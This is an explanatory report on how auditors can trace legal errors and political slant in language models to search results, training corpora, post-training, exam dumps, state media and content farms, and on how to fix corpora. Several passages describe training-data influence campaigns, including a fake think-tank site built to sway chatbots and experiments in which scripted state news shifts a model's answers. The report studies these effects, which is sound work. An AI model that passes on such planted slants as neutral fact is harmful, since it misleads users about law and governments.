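Suppose that, in December 2026, an assistant tells a company in Lyon: "Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must notify the supervisory authority within 96 hours of becoming aware of the breach." The deadline is still 72 hours. The auditor should first ask the question again in perhaps 20 different wordings, several times each, because a single wrong answer may be a fluke. If the error persists, these checks help to separate the causes:

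| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad page read at answer time | Switch web search off | The model answers 72 |
| Post-training | Test the model as it was before post-training | The earlier model favours 72 |
| Outdated true page | Ask about several dates | The wrong answer was correct on an earlier date |
| Another country's rule | Name the country, then omit it | Naming the country corrects the answer |
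| False page in training | Search the corpus for the claim | Many pages make the same error |
| Too few pages on the rule | Count the correct pages in the corpus | There are few, and the model's answers vary |
| Invention by the model | Look for the detail in the corpus and in official records | It is in neither |

Several causes can act together. The last two overlap because a model trained on too little text about a rule may make something up.

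### Switching search off

DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, distinguishes between a model's training data and the text it looks up while answering. A content farm page published yesterday can't have been in the training data, but an assistant with web search can still base today's answer on it.

To compare the two, the auditor asks the same set of questions with search on and with search off. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the model answers "96 hours" in 30 of 100 runs with search and in 4 of 100 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

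0.30 − 0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) ≈ 0.26 ± 0.10

Search therefore raises the error rate by about 16 to 36 percentage points. The tests with and without search should use the same interface and standing instructions, and otherwise be identical. If the auditor tests the website with search and the API without it, the difference could come from the interface, as in the dispute over the October voting test.

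The next step is to find the page the error came from. The citation next to the answer is a poor guide, because assistants also cite pages that don't support what they write. States United cites a study for The New York Times in which this happened in 37% to 56% of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model.

A better method is to save the pages the search returned, put them in the prompt with search off, and check that the error recurs. The auditor then corrects one page at a time. If changing "96" to "72" on one page changes the answer, that page caused the error. This experiment costs a few cents, while a similar one on training data is rarely affordable.

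If the page is an accurate article about the 96-hour proposal, the auditor can add "The deadline is still 72 hours" to it and ask the model again. If that fixes the answer, clearer writing would have prevented the error. Otherwise, the model is misreading the page.

### Changing the date and the country

If the error persists without search, the auditor can ask what the deadline was on different dates. It was 72 hours on 1 October 2025, before the Digital Omnibus proposal, and still 72 hours on 1 December 2026. A model that outputs 72 for the first date and 96 for the second was probably trained on text about the proposal and is treating it as law. If it outputs 96 for both, it may have learned the wrong number for the rule itself.

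If a model's training data ended before November 2025, the proposal can't have caused the error.

Another wrong answer, "24 hours", may come from the European Commission's first draft of the GDPR. The 2012 draft set that limit, and many articles accurately described it at the time. To check this, the auditor could ask the model what the 2012 draft required and what the final law requires. If the model answers both correctly but says 24 hours when asked only about "the GDPR", it has learned the correct rule but confuses it with the draft.

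Pages that give 2 August 2026 as the start date for the EU AI Act's Annex III rules are a clearer example of text that was once correct but is now outdated. Correcting a model whose training data ended before the 2026 amendment changed the date requires newer text, and deleting false pages would not help.

Official documents can also teach a model a lot of outdated law, even when they are accurate. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed.

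They also tested the effect of using the wrong version of a law by asking 13 models about past cases and giving them either the text in force at the time, which was the correct one, or today's text. Using today's text lowered the score by an average of 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but made no difference where it had changed only the wording. Where the law had been repealed, the score fell by 0.79 points. When the rule had changed, the models still cited nearly the same sections with either text, so checking only the citations could miss the error, just as checking that an answer mentions Article 33 would miss a wrong deadline.

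To test whether a model applies the right country's law, the auditor can adapt the method of Yang and colleagues, who pair the same neutral facts with the rules of different legal systems. For example, the auditor could ask what a shop must do after discovering that someone has copied its customers' data, placing the shop in Lyon, Leeds or Houston, or naming no place. In Lyon and Leeds, the shop has 72 hours to notify the regulator, but the regulators are different. In Houston, it has 60 days to tell its customers.

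If the model answers correctly for all three cities but gives the Texas rule when the question names no place, it has learned the rules but defaults to the one for an American user. If it gives 60 days for Lyon, the error is more serious. It could come from a page like the invented one about the Munich clinic, or from a translation that omitted the state's name.

### Testing the model before post-training

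The remaining checks need an open model, ideally one whose developers have also published the training data. To test for the effect of post-training, the auditor compares the assistant with the pretrained model it was built from. A pretrained model continues text instead of answering questions, so the auditor gives it a sentence to finish:

> "Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must notify the supervisory authority of a notifiable breach no later than"

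The auditor then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "72" and "96". If the pretrained model assigns 72 a much higher probability but the assistant answers 96, the error probably arose in post-training. Giving both models the same unfinished sentence also helps, because a change of format alone can affect the answer.

Post-training on legal or local text doesn't necessarily improve legal knowledge. OpenThai 2.0 27B, a version of Qwen3.8 27B trained further for Thai, scored 5.10 on the Thai test with search, compared with 5.48 for the original. For GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash, 11.1% of the citations it gave from memory were invented, which is lower than the original's 14.9% but still high.

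The auditor can also put the text of Article 33 in the prompt. If the model then gives the right deadline and applies it properly, it can use the rule but did not recall it without the text. The test doesn't show why recall failed. The training data may have had too few correct pages, or enough wrong ones to outweigh them, and only examining the corpus can help the auditor tell which.

### Matching an answer to training text

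Methods that link a model's output to the training documents that may have produced it are called data attribution. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, does this by matching text. It works roughly as follows:

1. It finds passages in the model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and extends each one as far as the match continues.
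2. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, because almost any text contains phrases such as "in accordance with the law".
3. It retrieves training documents that contain these passages and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole conversation.

Searching the training data for the wording of a model's answer takes seconds, even for a corpus of trillions of tokens. The search shows which wording occurs in the data and on which pages, but not that the model would have answered differently without those pages.

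The wrong answer about Article 33 shows that a match can mislead. Its longest match might be "the controller must notify the supervisory authority within", which could come from hundreds of pages that give the correct deadline of 72 hours. OLMoTrace would then link the wrong answer to accurate pages. The model could have learned the error from a content farm's article stating that "firms get four days to tell the watchdog", which shares no distinctive phrase with the answer.

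Even an exact match for the whole sentence would not prove that the matching page caused the error. The model could have learned the same claim from many differently worded pages, so removing that page might not change its answer. It could also have combined a common legal phrase with a wrong number on its own.

A baseline can help an auditor distinguish memorised text from ordinary legal language. Zubaer and colleagues used one to check whether models had memorised the German reference solutions. For each opinion the models wrote, they measured the longest run of words it shared with the solution to the same case, and the longest it shared with the solutions to four other cases. The medians were seven and five words, so most of the overlap came from ordinary legal language. Only five opinions exceeded their baseline by 20 words or more, and in all five the matching text was a quotation from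 a source such as a statute, the exam question or a court judgment. An auditor who looked only at the longest match, 38 words, could have mistaken a quotation for memorisation.

For the breach deadline, searching for the claim is more useful than searching for the wording of the model's answer. The auditor looks for pages where "GDPR" and "breach" appear close to any deadline, in figures or words, and reads a sample. Suppose 1,000 pages give a deadline. If 40 of them wrongly give 96 hours as current law, they probably don't explain why a model nearly always answers 96 hours. If 600 do, they are a likely explanation. The auditor should count pages in the version of the corpus that the developers used, after filtering and deduplication, and count a page once for each time the model was trained on it.

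Another type of data attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if developers removed a given document from the training data, by calculating how training on that document would have shifted the model's parameters. This comes closer to showing whether the document caused the answer, but the method is approximate and takes a lot of computation for large models, so a controlled training run is still the surest test.

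Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, uses "attribution" in a different sense, to mean finding which words in a legal passage most influenced how small models classified it. This method can show that the words "supervisory authority" in a question influenced a model's answer, but not which training page the model learned the deadline from.

### Leaked exam questions

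Exam dumps can raise a model's test score while teaching it false law, which makes some of its wrong answers hard to notice. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 exam questions correctly, and then trains on a dump of all 100 whose answer key is wrong for ten of them. If the model memorises the key, its score rises to 90. But if the errors are spread evenly, it now gets seven questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

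The result is even worse if the test's makers took their questions and answers from the same dump. The model then scores 100, because the test counts its ten wrong answers as right. Gema and colleagues found a few wrong answer keys among MMLU's law questions, so this can happen, though probably on a small scale.

One defence is to keep the questions private. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published one set of 498 cases and kept a similar set of 500 secret. Any model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it. For the 13 models they have compared so far, each model's two scores differed by at most 0.16 points out of 10. They also cite an earlier project that wrote a private version of a public arithmetic test. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private version.

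For a test that is already public, the auditor can reword the questions. Changing the order of the options catches a model that has memorised only a letter. A complete rewrite catches one that has memorised the wording, but it might also make the questions harder. The auditor therefore needs a comparison set of newly written questions, also in two wordings. Suppose the model's score falls from 88% to 71% on the public questions and from 74% to 72% on the new ones. The part of the fall that suggests memorisation is:

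(88 − 71) − (74 − 72) = 15 percentage points

The model's mistakes can be more revealing than its score. If an exam dump gives the wrong answer to 30 questions, the auditor can check how often the model chooses the same wrong option, and compare that rate with the rate for a model whose training data predates the dump. Errors that examiners plant in their answer keys would be especially useful for this comparison.

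Rewording a question can also show what the model learned from a wrong answer. Suppose a dump asks how many hours a controller has to report a notifiable breach, offers 24, 48, 72 and 96, and marks 96 as correct. The model chooses 96. The auditor then asks an open question: "A hospital in Lyon discovers at 3 p.m. on Tuesday that someone has copied its patients' records and is selling them. By when must it notify the regulator?"

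If the model answers 3 p.m. on Friday, it has applied the correct 72-hour deadline, and the dump affected only its answer to the exam question. If it answers 3 p.m. on Saturday, it is applying the false rule to a new case, and a hospital that relied on that answer could notify the regulator a day late.

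## Testing answers about governments and what the law should be

No official text can settle a normative question, such as whether the EU should extend the deadline for reporting a data breach to 96 hours. An auditor can only measure whether some body of text has shifted a model's answers, and in which direction.

Most research on such shifts concerns state media and partisan writing. These texts can be well written and are often meant to persuade. Content farms publish careless text that often promotes no position, so results for state media may not apply to them.

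### Measuring a shift

An auditor can ask each question in opposite forms, such as whether the EU should extend the deadline to 96 hours and, in a separate conversation, whether it should keep the 72-hour limit. A model that answers yes to both is agreeing with whichever option the auditor names. The auditor can also keep the wording and change the subject, for instance by asking whether the US Supreme Court is corrupt and then whether China's Supreme People's Court is.

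In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. One statement calls for free childcare at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negated and a reversed one, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The resulting score runs from −1 (always against a policy) to 1 (always in favour), and a model that answers inconsistently scores close to 0.

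The auditor can also ask a model the same question in two languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, did this in English and Chinese. They translated each answer into the other language, so that raters saw both answers in one language and could not tell which was the original. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question. The assistants had no written definition of "favourable" and guessed when they were unsure. If the language of the question makes no difference, raters should choose each language's answers about half the time. With 200 questions, any share between about 43% and 57% is compatible with no difference.

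This measure shows the direction of a shift but not its size. Even if raters prefer the Chinese answer 80% of the time, both answers may condemn the court, one slightly more mildly. The auditor should also have raters judge each answer by itself.

Differences between languages don't show what caused them either. To find the cause, the auditor has to compare the model with one trained without the text in question.

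A factual error can also look like an opinion. A model may argue for the 96-hour deadline only because it treats the deadline as current law. Including Article 33 and the proposal's current status in the prompt removes that confusion.

### State-scripted text in a training corpus

Waight and colleagues searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for text from two collections of Chinese state writing. The first contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. The second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

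They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using a measure called cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in each document. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they have the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. They set the threshold low because web pages often contain a copied passage among other material. Two readers checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

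About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the name or term.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, describes state text as 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure includes state text on any site, but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to about 12.

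Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. The study classifies these only as commercial, so it is unclear whether any are content farms. But a site can spread a government's position even if its publisher has no political position.

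Commercial models' training data is secret, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised state text. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that text, gave five models the first ten words of each, and counted how often the model produced a near-copy of the rest. The models produced near-copies for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so the models were probably trained on state text. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the test on models from 2026 and found substantially higher rates.

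### Further training on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by further pretraining an open model, Llama 2 13B, which they chose because it had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The unscripted articles resembled the scripted ones in topic, year and length. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents and then gave it the same post-training in English.

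The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a model that had only the post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Since the unscripted news covered similar topics, the extra effect probably came from how the scripts presented those topics.

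The models gave clearly different answers when asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

Shifts in judgement can also bring factual errors. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the model trained on ordinary web pages said they were and described the electoral system as multi-party, although the Communist Party controls it in practice.

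Scripted news had the strongest effect on questions in Chinese. The effect carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese in the model's vocabulary. Answers about other countries changed much less.

One of the journal's referees rightly objected that the experiment was little like commercial training, in which state text is a small part of a mixture that also includes neutral and critical writing. The model was also trained on the scripted articles last, and recent text tends to have more influence. The researchers accept that they do not know how closely their setup imitates commercial training. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, but the 6,400 articles it used are not an estimate of how many it would take to shift a commercial model.

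### Commercial models by language and country

If state text has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable than its English one 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

The researchers then used language models as judges to test more models and questions. The share for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, both 2024 models. Correcting the judges' ratings with a sample of human ratings changed the results little. Many questions were about law, such as whether a country's courts, legislature or legal system are fair, corrupt or trustworthy, but the results combine these with questions about parties, elections and central banks. The pattern also held for 822 questions that users had asked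 ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

A wider test covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

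Messing's rerun on 2026 models found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this tendency across 38 countries, so the pattern also appears in newer models. But the correlation has several possible explanations. Censorship removes criticism from the web as well as adding praise, and people in countries with little press freedom may choose to write different things.

A smaller test in the study's supplement concerned official rules instead of opinions. The researchers collected childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive each dose. Where the local schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. GPT-4o gave the correct local age in an estimated 8% of cases for a country home to 60% of its language's speakers, and in 17% for a country home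 to 98%. These models are old, but the same problem could affect legal questions. The language of a question may be enough to change the tone of an answer about a government without making the model state that government's rules correctly.

### State media from 136 countries

China is only one source of state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from state media websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or about 58 million after removing repeats between crawls. They used the State Media Monitor database's ratings of each outlet's independence, which separate public broadcasters such as the BBC from outlets whose editorial line the state controls.

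Under the 2025 ratings, controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Under the 2022 ratings, their share rose from 33% to 82%. The results differ partly because the database has since reclassified the US government's international broadcaster as controlled.

The rise looks less dramatic as a share of all English pages, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%:

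| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.36% × 0.39 ≈ 0.14% | 0.19% × 0.93 ≈ 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.36% × 0.61 ≈ 0.22% | 0.19% × 0.07 ≈ 0.01% |

Controlled outlets have a slightly larger share than in 2013, while independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since late 2024 to publishers opting out of crawling.

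State media matters more in languages with little other text. It makes up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and in each language about three-fifths of the state media pages come from government-controlled outlets. State media makes up 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters.

The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. An auditor who searches only by web address could therefore miss most of the state text in a corpus.

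Li and colleagues also compared controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets, with 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones in their English sample. On most topics concerning Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements. They wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Krestnikov's experiments with mathematical errors suggest that such an imbalance could matter. Models in those experiments usually favoured a consistent false rule once it was in the majority, though nobody has tested this for Crimea.

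### Answers that draw on retrieved articles

State media can also influence an answer through search, even if the model wasn't trained on it. Li and colleagues tested this by asking four models from 2024 to choose which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The 720 questions were in the languages of the countries that claim the territories, and the models answered using articles the researchers had retrieved.

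When the articles came only from the country whose language the question used, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles the country had published in English for foreign readers. The researchers compared how often answers agreed with Wikipedia when the question was in the language of the country that controls the territory and when it was in another claimant's language. For two of the models, the relative gap between the two rates exceeded 100%.

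Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed with Wikipedia least often. Overall, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8.

The researchers call agreement with Wikipedia "factuality". That term seems too strong for questions of sovereignty, where the correct answer is often what is in dispute. A model that has just been given Wikipedia text will also tend to agree with it. The differences between languages are better evidence, because the country a territory belongs to does not depend on whether the question is asked in Russian or Ukrainian.

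### Political content in open training data

Ceron and colleagues examined partisan content more generally. They sampled about 1.4 million English documents from the training data of three open models, excluding code and mathematics collections. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Documents without a clear political position counted as neutral.

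| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preferred and rejected answers | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

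Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true left-to-right ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on news. The ratios don't measure quality, so a careless blog post counts as much as a careful essay.

The researchers then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the data's position is:

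(S − O) / (S + O)

A topic with 60 documents in favour and 40 against has a position of 0.2. The correlation between the data's positions and the model's averaged 0.88 across the pairs of models and datasets. It was 0.91 to 0.96 for the Olmo 3 models. For Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, and many of Pythia's answers were unusable. "Law and order" had one of the weakest positions in most of the datasets and models.

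These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight issues. The positions in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. A better test would be to train a model on a corpus with clearly different positions and check whether its answers matched those positions.

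### The case for post-training

A rival explanation is that companies determine most of a model's normative answers in post-training, when they teach it how to respond to contentious questions. If so, the opinions in the pretraining corpus would matter much less.

Post-training data for Olmo 3 has a stronger political lean than any of the pretraining datasets, and its example answers take a significantly stronger position on five of the eight issues. In the Llama 2 experiment, post-training in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect of scripted news. Graf and colleagues also found that post-training removed most of a planted preference for one company.

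Differences between developers also fit this explanation. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. Messing found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same tendency in both languages. If only the language of the training text mattered, DeepSeek's English answers should look more like those of American models. But DeepSeek may also use different pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

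The strongest evidence against the rival explanation comes from Olmo 3, the only model in Ceron and colleagues' study with public data for both stages. Before any post-training, it already leaned the same way on the policy issues, though less strongly, so post-training seems to have amplified existing positions. A company's general policy on political questions also doesn't easily explain why the same model favours a government more in one language than in another, or why that difference varies with press freedom.

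Both explanations may be partly right. If companies do most of their post-training in English, it could determine the model's English answers while pretraining text keeps more influence over its answers in other languages. To test this, an auditor could ask an open model the paired questions in several languages, before and after post-training. Before post-training, the auditor would again have to give the model sentences to complete and compare the probabilities of opposite endings.

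### Content farms and exam dumps

None of these studies measures how content farms or exam dumps affect normative answers. Waight and colleagues used text with a consistent message, and Ceron and colleagues classified documents by political position, regardless of quality. The effect of carelessly written pages is therefore unknown, and the 80% figure for scripted news can't be used to estimate it.

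Content farms may have a smaller effect than scripted articles, because scripted articles repeat the same judgements in similar words, while a farm may praise a law on one page and attack it on the next. But a farm can have a consistent slant without a political aim. For example, a farm that earns fees by referring readers to lawyers has a reason to encourage them to sue, and many such sites could make a model too favourable to litigation. Farms that copy news can also spread a government's position unintentionally.

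Exam dumps might make a model too certain about what the law should be. Suppose a dump asks which breach-reporting deadline best protects the public, and the only correct answer in its key is 72 hours. A model that learned this answer could present a contested policy as settled, even if the examiners only meant to test knowledge of the current rule.

Some sites use the methods of a content farm to spread a deliberate message. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes how an advertising firm used Israeli government money to build a website for a fake American think tank. In nine days the site published about 100 reports without bylines, totalling more than half a million words, reportedly to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. The article gives no measurement of whether this worked. An auditor should count such a site as deliberate influence, even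 if its operators produced the text hastily.

The further-training experiment would also work well for studying content farms. Researchers would train one copy of an open model on farm pages about law and government, and another on ordinary pages matched for topic, date and length. After the same post-training, both copies would answer paired questions about what the law should be. Raters would record which answers favour a given policy and whether they acknowledge the opposing view, since careless text might change how certain a model sounds without changing which side it favours. Comparing the first copy with a third, trained on the same farm pages minus any passages that match state media, would show how much of any shift came from copied propaganda.

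## Choosing what to remove, add or label

A developer who finds bad legal text in a corpus can remove it, outweigh it with better text, label it or rewrite it. Each remedy suits a different kind of error:

| Remedy | Errors it suits | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing pages | Errors concentrated on a few sites | Checking what else the rule removes | Losing accurate text |
| Adding official text | Rules that few pages state | Collecting the text and keeping it current | Adding repealed law |
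| Labelling source, date and country | Pages that were right at another time or place | Working out the labels | Wrong or vague labels |
| Rewriting | Poor prose on accurate pages | Running a language model over every page | Making a false claim look reliable |

### Removing sites and pages

A domain blocklist is a list of websites whose pages a pipeline drops. It works best when all the pages on a site are equally bad, so it suits a spam network better than a law firm's site with some outdated newsletters. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* found that 43% to 62% of the variation in pages' quality scores lies between sites, and the rest lies among pages on the same site. The share of good pages in a three-page sample from a site correlated at 0.53 with the share among the site's other pages. A small sample can therefore show which sites to review first, but it is a poor reason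 to block one. The scores also predict usefulness for training, not legal accuracy.

Blocking by keyword is riskier. In *Mecellem Models*, Uğur, Göksu and colleagues (2026) dropped web pages with adult or gambling terms in their addresses from their corpus for Turkish law, but exempted an allowlist of known legitimate sources. A legal corpus needs such a list because courts and regulators publish pages about gambling licences and sexual offences. Filtering by words in the text causes the same problem. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) point out that judges quote racist and obscene language from the evidence, so a filter based on such words would remove judgments about discrimination.

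Reusable corpus tests like those for Slovak take few resources to run on every new crawl, and Šuppa and colleagues provide a program that uses them to list pages to drop. A legal team could write its own tests, such as a search for "GDPR" near "60 days", but people should read the matches before deleting anything.

A language model can also be used to find false claims directly, but the results depend on its instructions. *AutoData* (2026) uses a model to list the factual errors in training documents, and instructs it to skip statements that used to be true "unless clearly wrong today". An explainer that gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's high-risk rules could pass if the model lacks information about the amendment. Gan and colleagues count factual accuracy towards a page's quality score and then delete low-scoring sentences from the pages they keep. In legal text, this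 could remove an exception such as "This does not apply if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk", which would make an accurate page false.

### How strict filters lose good law

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, shows how much useful text a pipeline can lose. The researchers searched for web pages that helped answer factual questions, then checked whether their corpus contained them. Only 35% of the pages had reached the final corpus. Another 41% had never been collected, and filters had discarded the remaining 24%, or about two in five of the useful pages that Yandex had collected. The questions covered many subjects besides law.

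*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested heuristic filters on 5,000 pages. A language model rated 31% to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping, depending on the rule.

Legal text is especially vulnerable to filters that favour general knowledge. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, extended Essential AI's labels with two more, for how quickly a page goes out of date and how closely it is tied to a place. They then trained models on pages with particular labels. Their definitions suggest what would happen to three kinds of legal text:

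| Text | Probable label | Filter that would drop it |
|---|---|---|
| National statute | Mostly local or regional | Keep only universal content |
| Council notice about new parking rules | Highly localized, time-sensitive | Keep only universal or timeless content |
| Plain-language guide to reporting a data breach | General audience | Keep only more advanced content |

All three filters improved results in mathematics and coding. Keeping only universal content slightly lowered MMLU scores, which the researchers attribute to the loss of text on subjects such as law and regional history.

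Filters for rich language can have a similar effect, because statutes repeat terms such as "controller" on purpose to avoid a synonym that might suggest a different meaning. Uğur and colleagues measured the proportion of different base words in each Turkish text. Raising the minimum from 50% to 65% would have cut the collection from 8.7 million samples to 1.6 million, so they kept the lower threshold.

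A separate threshold for legal topics avoids some of these losses. The developer can set it by checking how many accurate and inaccurate pages, as already coded by lawyers, pass at each level. A larger classifier may also help judge legal pages, if filters that use less compute narrow down the corpus first. Yandex estimated that running its largest classifier on every page would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Putting smaller models in front of it cut the compute more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents.

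### Adding statutes and judgments

Official text is the obvious thing to add. The best-known early collection is Pile of Law, which Henderson and colleagues released in 2022. It holds about 256 gigabytes of English text from 35 sources, including court opinions, statutes, regulations and contracts, and most of it concerns the United States. The researchers were mainly interested in what developers could learn from how courts handle private and offensive material. For example, US federal courts normally publish the names of the parties to a civil case, while German courts remove all identifying details from their judgments, so a developer's choice of courts affects how much personal information enters the training data.

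National collections have to balance different kinds of legal text. In *HukukBERT*, Öztürk, Türkoğlu and Buz-Yalug (2026) gathered 27 gigabytes of Turkish text, mostly from official databases. Rulings of the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest court for civil and criminal cases, made up 16.2 gigabytes, and legislation only 0.3. They removed nearly 2 million duplicate rulings and cut the rest from 14.5 to 3.5 gigabytes. They also increased the legislation to about 4.7 gigabytes, presumably by repeating it, and its share rose from 1% to 25%.

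About 0.15 gigabytes of that legislation had been repealed. Repealed law helps explain old cases, but a model could treat it as current if the text doesn't mention the repeal. The finished model filled in missing legal terms correctly 84.4% of the time, 5.6 percentage points more than the next best model. That test measures legal vocabulary, so it would not show whether the model had learned repealed rules.

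The Turkish corpus of Uğur and colleagues is much larger, at 112.7 billion tokens, but only about 3.5 billion come from court decisions. Academic theses supply 9.6 billion, and most of the rest is general web text. Extracting the text of scanned documents took 100 computing nodes, so official text can take a lot of computing to process even when it is free to download.

### The Alice AI legal corpus

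Yandex's work on Russian law, published in November 2026, is the fullest recent account of fixing a model's legal knowledge through its training data. The researchers first sorted their legal test questions and training documents by area of law. The web text leaned towards criminal and international law, while users of Yandex's assistant, Alice, more often asked practical questions, including some about administrative law. When given the number of a statutory article and asked for its text, the model was right only 6% of the time.

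They then built a new legal corpus in four steps:

1. **Selecting web pages.** Classifiers labelled documents by relevance to law, type of source, area of law, jurisdiction, rank among legal acts, usefulness and quality.
2. **Collecting the codes.** A program followed links to find pages with Russian legal codes, and a model picked out the individual articles. The researchers removed duplicates and identified repealed provisions.
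3. **Generating new text.** Models wrote questions with detailed answers based on legal documents, and explanations in the style of a textbook.
4. **Checking it.** The researchers checked citations to legal acts, removed incorrect references and repetitive text, and excluded acts no longer in force.

In training experiments with each type of text, the primary sources and the synthetic questions and answers helped most consistently. Educational texts and dialogues helped on some tests, depending on the mix. Rewrites produced by scripts gave no consistent benefit, so the researchers left them out.

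In a small training run, the new corpus raised the score on a fairly demanding expert law test by 5 percentage points. Legal experts wrote the test's questions after finding errors in several models' answers to real users' queries. A second expert then answered each question independently, which led to corrections in about 20% of cases.

The result doesn't show which part of the work helped. The new corpus added statutes, practical material and synthetic text, and excluded repealed acts and wrong references. The gain could come almost entirely from better coverage. To separate the effect of adding text from that of removing errors, Yandex would have to train four versions of the model: one on the original corpus, one with only the errors removed, one with only the new text added, and one with both changes.

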